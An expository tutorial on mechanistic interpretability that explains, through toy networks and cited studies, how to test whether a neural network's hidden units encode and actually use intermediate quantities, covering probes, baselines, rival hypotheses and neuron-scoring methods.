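# Checking whether hidden units carry interpretable intermediate quantities

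## What it means for a unit to carry an intermediate quantity

An intermediate quantity is a value that a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output, such as a carry digit in a long addition, or the country where a landmark stands when the question asks for that country's capital. Researchers often find an internal number that seems to hold such a value. Checking whether it does, and whether the network's answer depends on it, is a recurring task in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the working assumptions behind much of the field: a network's internal numbers encode the variables of a computation, successive layers transform and combine those variables, and the whole implements an algorithm that people can understand to some degree.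 These assumptions may not hold for a given network, so a claim about a particular unit needs its own evidence.

### Units and hidden states

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in layers made up of units, also known as neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The designers specify how the network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the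 Inside*), so nobody tells a hidden unit what to compute.

The activations at one layer form a vector, or list of numbers, called the layer's hidden state. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate hidden state for each token position. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, each hidden state has 768 numbers. Each layer of a transformer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them. The attention part of the layer moves information between positions, while the MLP, a small ordinary neural network, processes each position separately.

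A network can store a quantity in a single neuron or along a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of coordinates, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A direction yields one number per input, as a neuron does, so "unit" can cover it too. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no operation singles out individual coordinates in the hidden state that a transformer's layers pass along, so a value can just as well lie along a direction there. Inside an MLP, however, the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Barez and colleagues give this as the reason a single neuron in an MLP can meaningfully stand for one concept.

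### What counts as an intermediate quantity

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, define an intermediate as a quantity that a transformer uses during its computation but that is not a direct input or output. In symbols,

Y = g(X, I),

where X is the input, Y the output, g the method of computation and I the intermediate of that method. Their simplest example is a straight line through the origin. The network sees some pairs of numbers (x, y) that all satisfy y = wx for the same unstated slope w, then a new x, and has to supply the matching y. If it works out the slope and multiplies, then I = w and g(X, w) = wx.

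The task does not require the network to compute the slope, w. Suppose the known pair is (2, 6) and the new x is 5. One method divides 6 by 2 to get the slope, 3, then multiplies it by 5 to get 15. Another divides 5 by 2 to find that the new x is 2.5 times the old one, then multiplies 6 by 2.5. This also gives 15, but without computing the slope. Kantamneni and colleagues use these two methods to show that a network can predict y perfectly without encoding w. Two methods for the same task can therefore have different intermediate quantities.

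Their definition also requires that the network use the quantity. Until someone has shown that the network uses w, w is strictly speaking a candidate, meaning a quantity that a person would compute but the network might not.

### Two networks for one task

A small artificial case makes the difference concrete. The task is to compute

y = (a + b)c

from three input numbers a, b and c. Network A has a hidden unit s = a + b. It passes c along unchanged, and its last step multiplies s by c. Network B has two hidden units, one holding ac and the other bc, and its last step adds them. By the distributive law the two networks give the same output on every input, and both are always right. On the input a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 they proceed as follows.

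| Network | Hidden values | Last step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | s = 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 × 4 | 20 |
| B | ac = 2 × 4 = 8 and bc = 3 × 4 = 12 | 8 + 12 | 20 |

The sum 5 appears in A but not in B. It cannot be worked out from B's hidden units either, because the input a = 4, b = 6, c = 2 also gives them the values 8 and 12, but its sum is 10. Someone who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart, however many examples they collected.

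Network B also works in steps, since it forms two products and then adds them. So the question about a network is usually whether it works in the steps that someone has proposed, rather than whether it works in steps at all.

(The toy networks cheat a little. An ordinary unit can form a + b outright, with weights of 1, 1 and 0 on the three inputs, but it cannot multiply two of its inputs. Enough ReLU units together can approximate a product, and *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) gives a recursive construction that does so for two numbers between 0 and 1. Networks A and B simply multiply exactly.)

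Large language models show a similar split. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, tasks of the form g(f(x)), which require applying one function and then another. Two of the tasks were "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double". In the first task, a network given 699 could compute 709 and then double it to get 1418, but since 2(x + 10) = 2x + 20, it could also get the answer without ever forming 709. Across all the tasks, the model sometimes showed a clear sign of f(x) midway through its layers and sometimes gave the right answer with no detectable sign of it. The two arithmetic tasks differed in this respect, although only the number added had changed. Failing to detect f(x) is weaker evidence that it is absent than we have for network B, where the sum is absent by construction, because the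 model may represent the value in a form that the readout missed.

### Encoded, used, composed

"This unit carries a + b" can mean at least three things, and each asks more of the network than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the unit, or the hidden state, encodes the quantity, meaning that a stated kind of readout can recover it from the activations. The claim has to specify the kind of readout. For example, if a unit holds the square of a + b, a readout that takes square roots can recover the sum, but one that only rescales can't recover it exactly. The claim fails if the stated readout can't recover the value on inputs that weren't used to fit the readout.

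A network uses an encoded quantity if changing the encoded value changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. In network A, with c = 4, changing the encoded sum s from 5 to 6 must change the answer from 20 to 24. If the answer stays at 20 or changes to 21, the hypothesis about how A uses the sum is wrong.

The strongest claim is the compositional interpretation, that the network first computes the intermediate quantity and then computes the output from it, with each step corresponding to an identifiable part of the network. Evidence that a and b also affect the answer without passing through s would count against this claim. For example, a network that works like A when c is positive and like B when c is negative would encode the sum and use it exactly as predicted on half of its inputs, but "add, then multiply" would be a false account of the whole network.

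The gap between the first two claims has caused the most trouble in practice. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues (2021) with the argument that successfully extracting a property from a network's activations is no evidence, for or against, that the network uses it. Neuroscientists had already faced the same problem with brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

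In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, with D giving the digit's position. The textbook formula divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by B. For N = 347, B = 10 and D = 1, this gives 34.7, then 34, then 4, the tens digit. The trained networks were right on 99.83% of combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. At the token holding D, a linear readout recovered the quotient (34.7 in the example) with an R² of 0.96, where R² is the share of the quotient's variation that the readout accounts for and 1 is perfect. But the information that reached the output positions from that token depended only on D, while the quotient also depends on N and B. The three inputs mostly travelled to the output by separate routes and met only there.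 This rules out the explanation that the network computes the quotient at the D token and sends it on, but the result covers only particular routes in one small network and leaves open how the output positions combine the three inputs.

There are intermediate stages between use and composition. Hu and colleagues distinguish between finding that a component matters to the output, identifying which operation it performs, and explaining how several such operations depend on one another. Philosophers also require the possibility of error. Following earlier work by Harding, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) holds that a part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. Network A's unit clearly meets the last condition. If a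 fault put 6 in it when a = 2 and b = 3, the unit would represent the sum incorrectly, and the network would give the wrong answer of 24, as expected from a sum of 6. A formal definition of composition requires more than these conditions, as do practical standards of proof, such as the four criteria that Kantamneni and colleagues propose for deciding whether a transformer uses a given method.

### Why people want to know

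Even if A and B normally give the same answers, they can fail on different inputs because they form different intermediate quantities. Suppose that no hidden unit can hold a value above 100, though the output can. When a = 60, b = 60 and c = 0.5, the right answer is 60. Network B gets it by adding 30 and 30, but network A's sum of 120 is capped at 100, so it answers 50. When a = 30, b = 10 and c = 5, the right answer is 200. A gets it by multiplying 40 by 5, but B's first product is capped at 100 instead of reaching 150, so it answers 150. Someone who knows which quantities each network forms can predict which inputs will break it.

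Geiger and colleagues think computational explanations are worth having in large part because they allow this kind of prediction, since people only observe a small sample of what a system does. There is some direct evidence that it works for language models. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied five tasks for which researchers had already identified some of the key internal variables. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. They changed the inputs in ways that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign, and tried to predict when the model would still be right. Checking whether the model still computed the key variables raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included using the model's own confidence. AUC-ROC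 measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A second use is to find the step at which an answer went wrong. When a language model adds two long numbers and one digit is too low by one, it probably dropped a carry; a digit too high by one suggests that it added a carry where there should have been none. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carry errors from wrong digits in this way. The inference assumes that the model adds the digits in each column correctly, which the paper supports with a separate check. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used the hidden states instead. In three-digit addition, simple readouts recovered both the model's upcoming answer and the correct answer, even when the two differed, which suggests that a correct value can be encoded without reaching the output. Detectors that they built on this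 finding distinguished right answers from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy. In longer worked problems, the detectors could identify a faulty step so that the model could retry it.

The most ambitious hope is to learn science from a trained network, since a model that predicts a natural process very well may have found a quantity that its makers did not think of. Planetary motion is a good test because the right intermediate quantity, the gravitational force, is already known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted orbits well, but when they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result depends heavily on the set-up. After they changed how the network received positions and made it more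 robust to its own errors, a transformer given a long stretch of past positions fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. One given only the most recent positions formed internal representations of the gravitational force, as in Newton's theory. These two transformers are larger versions of networks A and B, since both predict the orbit but only one represents the force.

Finding a quantity inside a model therefore does not show that nature works that way. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects to the whole approach because interpretability explains the model and not the world, and adds that its record on scientific models so far is mixed. Hu and colleagues are more hopeful, but they also treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world that needs to be tested with new data or experiments that do not depend on the model.

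## Stating the hypothesis and choosing what to test

The hypothesis "Network A adds, then multiplies" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which hidden unit holds the sum, or whether the input a can also affect the answer without going through the sum. A testable hypothesis specifies the variables, which of them depend on which, and which part of the network holds each one. It also has to be tested against alternative hypotheses, since a network that gives the right answers may compute them another way.

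### The hypothesis as a small algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write an algorithm as a graph of nodes and arrows. Input nodes hold the inputs, output nodes hold the answer, and inner nodes hold the intermediate quantities. An arrow runs from one node to another when the second depends directly on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so anyone can work out the values in order. For network A the graph has a single inner node, s:

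s = a + b (arrows a → s and b → s)

y = s × c (arrows s → y and c → y)

The missing arrows are also part of the hypothesis. No arrow runs directly from a to y, so changing a while holding s and c fixed must leave the answer unchanged. If someone overrides s, the answer must become the new value times c, whatever a and b are. To turn the graph into a claim about a network, the researcher adds an alignment map, which assigns part of the hidden state to each inner node. In network A, one unit stands for s.

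The formula for each node has to be exact, because similar formulas can predict different behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied a small transformer, trained on Python code, that had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They traced the decision to a single number that looked like the list's nesting depth. But the network computes this number by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so it shrinks as the list grows. "Depth" and "open brackets per token" therefore predict the same behaviour on short lists but not on long ones. The model did fail on very long nested lists, closing them with one bracket instead of two.

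### Writing the rivals beside it

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, if only because one can always add useless steps. Most of these are not worth considering, but some are serious competitors. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several algorithms that matched the same network under causal tests, and single algorithms that matched more than one part of it. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis until its serious competitors have failed them.

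The straight-line task shows what goes wrong without rivals. With (x₁, y₁) as the known pair and x₂ as the new x, a third short method, which starts by multiplying x₂ by y₁, joins the two described earlier:

| Intermediate quantity | Last step | Value for x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6, x₂ = 5 | Value for x₁ = 1, y₁ = 3, x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = y₁/x₁ | y₂ = w × x₂ | 3 | 3 |
| r = x₂/x₁ | y₂ = r × y₁ | 2.5 | 4 |
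| p = x₂ × y₁ | y₂ = p/x₁ | 30 | 12 |

All three give 15 on the first input and 12 on the second. Someone who looks only for the slope w in a network that computes r will find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the network does not work in steps. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers of different sizes on a longer version of this task, with many known pairs, and the smaller ones often showed no detectable encoding of w.

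The opposite mistake is to stop after finding the expected quantity. For a mass on a spring, Kantamneni and colleagues listed three standard numerical methods for computing the next position and velocity from earlier ones. Each uses the time step Δt and a 2 × 2 matrix **A** that contains the spring's frequency. The linear multistep method needs **A**Δt, the Taylor expansion needs powers of **A**Δt, and the exact solution needs the matrix exponential e^(**A**Δt). Their trained transformers encoded all three quantities well, and the matrix exponential best. All three depend on the same frequency and time step, which helps explain why none was encoded poorly. A team considering only the multistep method would have found **A**Δt and had no reason to look further.

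Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small until it added three numbers, X, Y and Z, without error, then compared seven graphs of what each layer might hold: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. They swapped part of the hidden states between inputs and counted how often the output changed as each graph predicted. The graphs with separate numbers fitted up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the graph for the total did. In between, none of the graphs for pairs fitted fully, but X + Y fitted better than the other two, probably because the model reads from left to right and has access to X, but not Z, when it processes Y. The graph for the total scored perfectly at every layer, but this isn't evidence of an intermediate step, because the graph's only inner node is the answer.

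### Inputs that separate the rivals

Writing down rivals helps only if the test inputs make them disagree. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with three true-or-false facts. The answer is true if the first two facts both hold, or if the third does. They found a place in the hidden states that seemed to carry the answer, and swaps there gave the predicted output about 78% of the time. The successes came mostly from inputs on which the first two facts did not both hold. On those inputs the answer is simply the third fact, so a feature that tracks the third fact alone passes for the whole answer. A researcher who had happened to use only such inputs would have seen a near-perfect result. (Li and colleagues also set aside inputs that the network gets wrong, so that its mistakes do not count against the interpretation.)

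For network A and its rivals, four inputs already do much of the work:

| a | b | c | a + b | ac | bc | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 5 | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

A unit that holds the sum must have the same activation on the top three rows, even though a and b vary across them and the answer changes in the third. It must have a different activation on (2, 8, 2), even though the answer there is again 20. Network B's two units fail this test because neither changes between (1, 4, 4) and (2, 8, 2).

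Ideally the quantity would vary independently of every input, but a sum s = a + b cannot, because its variance equals its covariance with a plus its covariance with b. If it were uncorrelated with both, it would not vary at all. When a and b are independent and have equal variance, a unit that carries only a already explains half the variance of s, so an R² of 0.5 is no evidence that the unit carries the sum. A test can distinguish the two cases by including groups of inputs with the same sum but different a, and others with the same a but different sums.

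The final answer is easier to separate from the sum. With a and b drawn evenly from 1 to 9 and c from 1 to 5, the sum and the answer have a correlation of about 0.59. Their covariance is the variance of the sum times the mean of c, so making c negative as often as positive brings the correlation to zero. The size of the answer still tends to grow with the sum, so the test also needs inputs like (2, 3, 4) and (2, 8, 2), which have equal answers but different sums.

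The same problem arises in language tasks. If every question asks for the capital of the country where a landmark stands, France always appears with Paris, and no test can distinguish a unit for the country from a unit for the answer. Adding questions about currency makes this possible, because the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in different countries but share the answer "the euro". French spelling is a surface cue for France, and including the Château Frontenac, which is in Canada, separates the spelling from the country. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way, because a swap may otherwise transfer several correlated variables at once. The contest described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) goes further by fixing each example's partner input in advance.

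Some inputs must also stay out of the fitting, because a flexible readout can memorise the sums of all 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9. Holding out some pairs tests whether the readout works on new combinations. Holding out every pair that adds up to 7 is a stricter test, because the readout then needs a scale on which 7 falls between 6 and 8.

### Fixing the site and the pass mark

"X+Y+Z=" has six tokens and GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so there are 72 places to look. If a test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, three or four of the 72 places will pass on average even if none carries the quantity. To guard against this, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, uses one part of the data to develop the measurements, a second to choose the site, and a third for a single final analysis. The choice of site depends on how well the hidden state encodes the quantity, never on where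 an intervention works.

The same study shows why the pass mark should be a margin over a control. It gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, and tested whether the models used this hint again when they explained their answers. In one model, a direction that recovered the hint with an R² of 0.95 had a clear effect on the next-word probabilities during the explanation. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels with the same procedure produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so both directions would have passed a test that required only a clear effect.

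One test on another model did meet the standard, but changing the hinted option also changed whether the hint agreed with the model's answer, so the data cannot show which change mattered. Eftekharizadeh takes a failed test to mean only "not established".

### Three views of how networks store information

A claim about "the unit" also depends on how one expects a network to store numbers. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses about this, each more permissive than the last.

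The privileged-basis hypothesis holds that individual neurons carry the information. A basis is a set of coordinate axes, and it is privileged if the network's operations single them out, as the activation function inside an MLP does. Most of the evidence is indirect, such as neurons with unusually large activations, but Sutter and colleagues also cite a meaningful neuron that Karpathy found in a language model in 2015.

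According to the linear representation hypothesis, information lies along directions or in linear subspaces, which several directions span together. A neuron is then just a special case. Suppose network A stored s and c as

h₁ = 0.6s + 0.8c and h₂ = −0.8s + 0.6c.

With s = 5 and c = 4, the two neurons hold 6.2 and −1.6, and neither equals the sum s. But 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ equals 5, and the next layer can compute the same combination. Some quantities need two directions. For example, the last digit d of a sum could be represented as a point on a circle at an angle of 36d degrees. The horizontal coordinate is the same for 3 and 7, and the vertical coordinate is the same for 1 and 4, so both are needed to identify the digit.

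Under the non-linear hypothesis, a network may store information in any arrangement, including curved ones. Networks are non-linear functions, so they need not store information linearly, and some clearly do not. Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' transformers encoded the slope w in a quadratic form. When the researchers set the encoded slope to 0.5, the outputs showed slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the network had stored the square. Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a general law. Abandoning it altogether creates a problem, however, because Sutter and colleagues prove that an alignment map with no restrictions can match almost any network to any algorithm. The plan should therefore specify beforehand which kind of encoding would count.

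### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts and affects the model's behaviour for each. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a hidden state than the state has dimensions. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three. When one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two features are present at that strength, each of their readouts is only 0.5. Superposition works if few features are present at a time, but this interference would be a problem for a sum, because its exact size matters.

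Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even with enough neurons for every feature.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small second network that researchers train on the hidden states of the first. It expands a hidden state h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds h by adding up learned directions, one for each entry of z. Training minimises

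‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets how hard training pushes them towards zero. Each entry of z is a feature and can serve as the unit under test. The push towards zero has a side effect that Barez and colleagues describe: a feature can have a low activation even when the concept is clearly present. That matters little for a yes-or-no concept, but it can distort a number. A transcoder is a related network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input by way of a similar sparse list.

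### The case for and against single neurons

Many researchers had given up on neurons as units of analysis, but recent work has partly reversed this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activation. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is roughly the number of features needed with sparse autoencoders.

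Earlier comparisons measured the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons' activations together, and needed sets about 100 times larger. Part of the case against neurons therefore came from measuring the output instead of the activations. Still, the neurons in a small set may be hard to interpret individually, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set is too large for a person to interpret easily. One response is to treat a group of neurons or features with similar meanings as a single unit, as Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) do in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*.

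Learned features overlap heavily with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many features whose weights nearly matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these made up 6 to 37% of the features but 58 to 83% of all feature activations. When they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, most of the features that appeared in both nearly matched a neuron. A feature that matches no neuron may therefore be specific to one training run, and anyone who picks one as the unit should check that it reappears in a second run.

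The same study contains the best argument against using neurons here. On an automated test of whether a unit has one consistent meaning, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably worse over their whole range of activations. A unit that carries a sum has to be readable when the sum is 2 as well as when it is 18, so a neuron that has a consistent meaning in its top examples may still fail. Transcoders also picked up some narrow concepts that neurons missed. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. These results all come from automated measures on base models with up to 27 billion parameters.

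Training can make neurons much easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The set of parts needed for a simple task was then roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. One model used two neurons to close a Python string with the right quotation mark, one that detected an opening quote and one whose sign gave the quote's type. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights, many of which have a readable role in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. The method needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability, and some units stay polysemantic. These results show that interpretable neurons are possible, but they give little evidence about how common such neurons are in the models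 people use.

On this evidence, single neurons are a sensible first choice inside an MLP, and directions or subspaces in the hidden states that pass between layers, where no axis is special. Learned features are worth trying when both fail. (*MIB* (2025), a benchmark, compares several of these options by swapping values between inputs.)

### A test plan for network A

The hypothesis is that network A computes s = a + b and then y = sc, with no other route from a or b to y, and that one named hidden unit holds s in the form αs + β for some constants α and β. The rival hypotheses are that this unit holds a alone, b alone, the answer y, or one of network B's products, ac or bc. The inputs are all 810 combinations of a and b from 1 to 9 with c from −5 to 5, excluding zero. The test set contains every input with a sum of 7 or 12, plus all inputs from 14 of the other 68 pairs of a and b, drawn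 at random before the network runs. This gives 270 test inputs and leaves 540 for fitting α and β. On the test inputs, the fitted line must recover s with an R² of at least 0.99, and inputs with the same a + b must give the same activation. Swapping the unit's value between test inputs must then always give the predicted answer, since A's arithmetic is exact (a trained network would need a lower threshold, also set in advance). For example, when (3, 4, 2) receives the value from (5, 7, 3), the answer must change from 14 to 12 × 2 = 24, whereas the rival hypotheses predict 18, 20, 36, 23 and 27, in the order listed above. If any of these tests fails, the claim is not established for this unit, but the failure does not show that the sum is absent from the network.

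## Measuring whether the unit tracks the quantity

The hypothesis for network A is that one hidden unit holds the sum s = a + b in the form αs + β. To check this, researchers only need to observe the network. They run it on many inputs, record the unit's activation each time, and compare the activations with the sums. When the claim is about a whole hidden state, they instead train a small model, called a probe, to predict the quantity from the activations.

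### Tracking by a single unit

The simplest check is to plot the unit's activation against the quantity, with one point per input. For a unit that holds αs + β, the points lie on a straight line. If they lie on a curve, the unit carries the sum in some other form. If the activation varies among inputs with the same sum, the unit responds to something besides the sum. The correlation between the activation u and the sum s,

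r = Cov(u, s) / √(Var(u) × Var(s)),

condenses the plot into one number, and its square is the R² of the best straight-line fit.

That number can hide a lot. The table compares four possible units over all 100 pairs of a and b from 1 to 10.

| Activation of the unit | On (1, 10) | On (5, 6) | R² with a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| (a + b)² | 121 | 121 | 0.95 |
| ab | 10 | 30 | 0.88 |
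| a + b − 16, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The unit that holds ab has an R² of 0.88, but it does not carry the sum, since its activation triples between two inputs that both add up to 11. The squared unit does carry the sum, and its R² is below 1 only because the fit is a straight line. The difference is easy to see on a plot, where the squared unit's points form a single curve while the ab unit's points spread out vertically at almost every sum.

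The same ten inputs activate all four units most strongly: the pairs that add up to 17 or more. Someone who looked only at those pairs might describe all four units as "a + b". But the bottom unit is inactive on the other 90 pairs, so its activation is the same for a sum of 2 as for a sum of 16.

For a yes-or-no description, such as "the sum is at least 15", precision and recall are more natural measures than correlation. Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit. The bottom unit is active on ten pairs, all of which fit, so its precision is 1. But 21 pairs have a sum of at least 15, so its recall is only 0.48.

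If a unit has graded activations, both measures depend on how strong an activation has to be to count, so they should be calculated at several cut-offs. For example, when the unit that holds ab is used to detect large sums, it makes errors only at cut-offs in the middle of the range. With a cut-off of 50, it detects sums of at least 15 perfectly. With a cut-off of 24, its precision and recall for sums of at least 11 are 0.94 and 0.89, because pairs such as (5, 5) pass and pairs such as (2, 10) do not.

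### How researchers score descriptions of neurons

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description of a neuron is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. The paper points out that this measures only recall, meaning the share of those inputs that fit the description. It treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity; if the neuron is the detector, as above, the same share is the precision. The raters never see inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

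Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017), an earlier method from computer vision, uses a stricter score. It compares a neuron's activity with human labels on images and computes their intersection over union, which is the amount of data where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the amount where at least one of the two holds. For the bottom unit and "at least 15", this is 10/21, or 0.48.

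Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept this score but searched for logical formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". On the same toy unit, "a is at least 8" has an overlap of 0.29, while "a is at least 8 and b is at least 8" reaches 0.73. The second formula fits fairly well but doesn't include the sum, which is the only thing the unit depends on. Both methods also reduce each activation to on or off, which discards the activation's size, the information needed to tell whether a unit tracks a number.

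More recent scores use the whole range of activations. In a method from Bills and colleagues (2023), described in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a language model predicts the neuron's activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also uses correlation, comparing human judgements with the neuron's activations over all inputs, partly because correlation passes the sanity checks proposed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. The choice of score affects conclusions, as it did in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoder features. Testing whether a neuron tracks a sum requires no raters, because a + b can be computed for every input.

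### Linear and non-linear probes

If the quantity might lie along an unknown direction, no single neuron has to track it. A linear probe searches for the direction. It predicts the quantity from the hidden state h as

ŝ = w · h + v,

where training chooses the weights w and the constant v. To predict a category, such as a country, the probe uses one set of weights per category and turns the results into probabilities. A non-linear probe is usually an MLP with one or two hidden layers, and it can also recover curved encodings, such as the squared slope that some of Kantamneni and colleagues' transformers stored. (They also used Taylor probes, which look for powers of a quantity, and reverse probes, which predict the hidden state from the quantity.)

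A non-linear probe can succeed by computing the quantity itself, so its success doesn't show that the network had computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, and doing extra validation when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe has failed.

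### What a probe finds in network B

Even a linear probe can appear to find a quantity that the network never forms. For example, network B never forms s = a + b, but a linear probe for s trained on B's two hidden units, ac and bc, can appear to find it when a, b and c are independent and uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

If c is fixed, the probe fits perfectly. With c = 4, for example, a + b is a quarter of ac + bc, so R² = 1.

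If c varies, the best linear probe gives ac and bc equal weight, because a and b play the same role. It therefore works from ac + bc = cs. The mean of c is 5.5 and the mean of c² is 38.5. The sum s has mean 11 and variance 16.5, so the mean of s² is 137.5. Since c and s are independent,

Cov(s, cs) = 5.5 × 16.5 = 90.75

Var(cs) = 38.5 × 137.5 − (5.5 × 11)² = 1633.5

R² = 90.75² / (16.5 × 1633.5) ≈ 0.31.

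Now suppose the layer also passes c along unchanged, as network A's does. On its own c is no help in predicting s, but the probe can use it to remove noise. Subtracting 11c from cs leaves c(s − 11), which has the same covariance with s but a much smaller variance:

Var(c(s − 11)) = 38.5 × 16.5 = 635.25

R² = 90.75² / (16.5 × 635.25) ≈ 0.79.

The network's arithmetic is the same in all three cases. Only the inputs and the contents of the hidden state differ, and R² goes from 1 to 0.31 to 0.79. If c took only the values 9 and 10, the probe with access to c would reach 0.997, above the pass mark of 0.99 in the test plan for network A.

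A non-linear probe does better still. Given ac, bc and c, it can learn to divide ac + bc by c, which yields a + b almost exactly. Without c, its accuracy is limited because different sums can produce the same pair of hidden values. Even a lookup table that lists the average sum for every possible pair reaches an R² of only about 0.71.

### Baselines from the input and from an untrained network

The probe's score of 0.79 on B's hidden state means little without the same probe's score on the raw input, which is 1 because a + b is a linear function of a and b. The sum is harder to read from the hidden state than from the input, so the probe gives no reason to think that the network computed it.

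A linear probe's result also fails to support a true claim about network A when compared with the same baseline, because its R² is 1 on both A's hidden state and the input. The evidence for A comes from the single unit, which reaches an R² of 1 by itself, while a alone or b alone explains only half the variance. A linear probe that clearly beats the input baseline is more informative for quantities that are not linear in the input, such as the slope y/x in the straight-line task.

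An untrained network is the other standard comparison, because the input can often be recovered from the output of random layers. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Probes on ELMo's second layer were right 96.6% of the time, and probes on untrained layers placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings were right 96.3% of the time, so training those layers improved probe accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

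### Control tasks and selectivity

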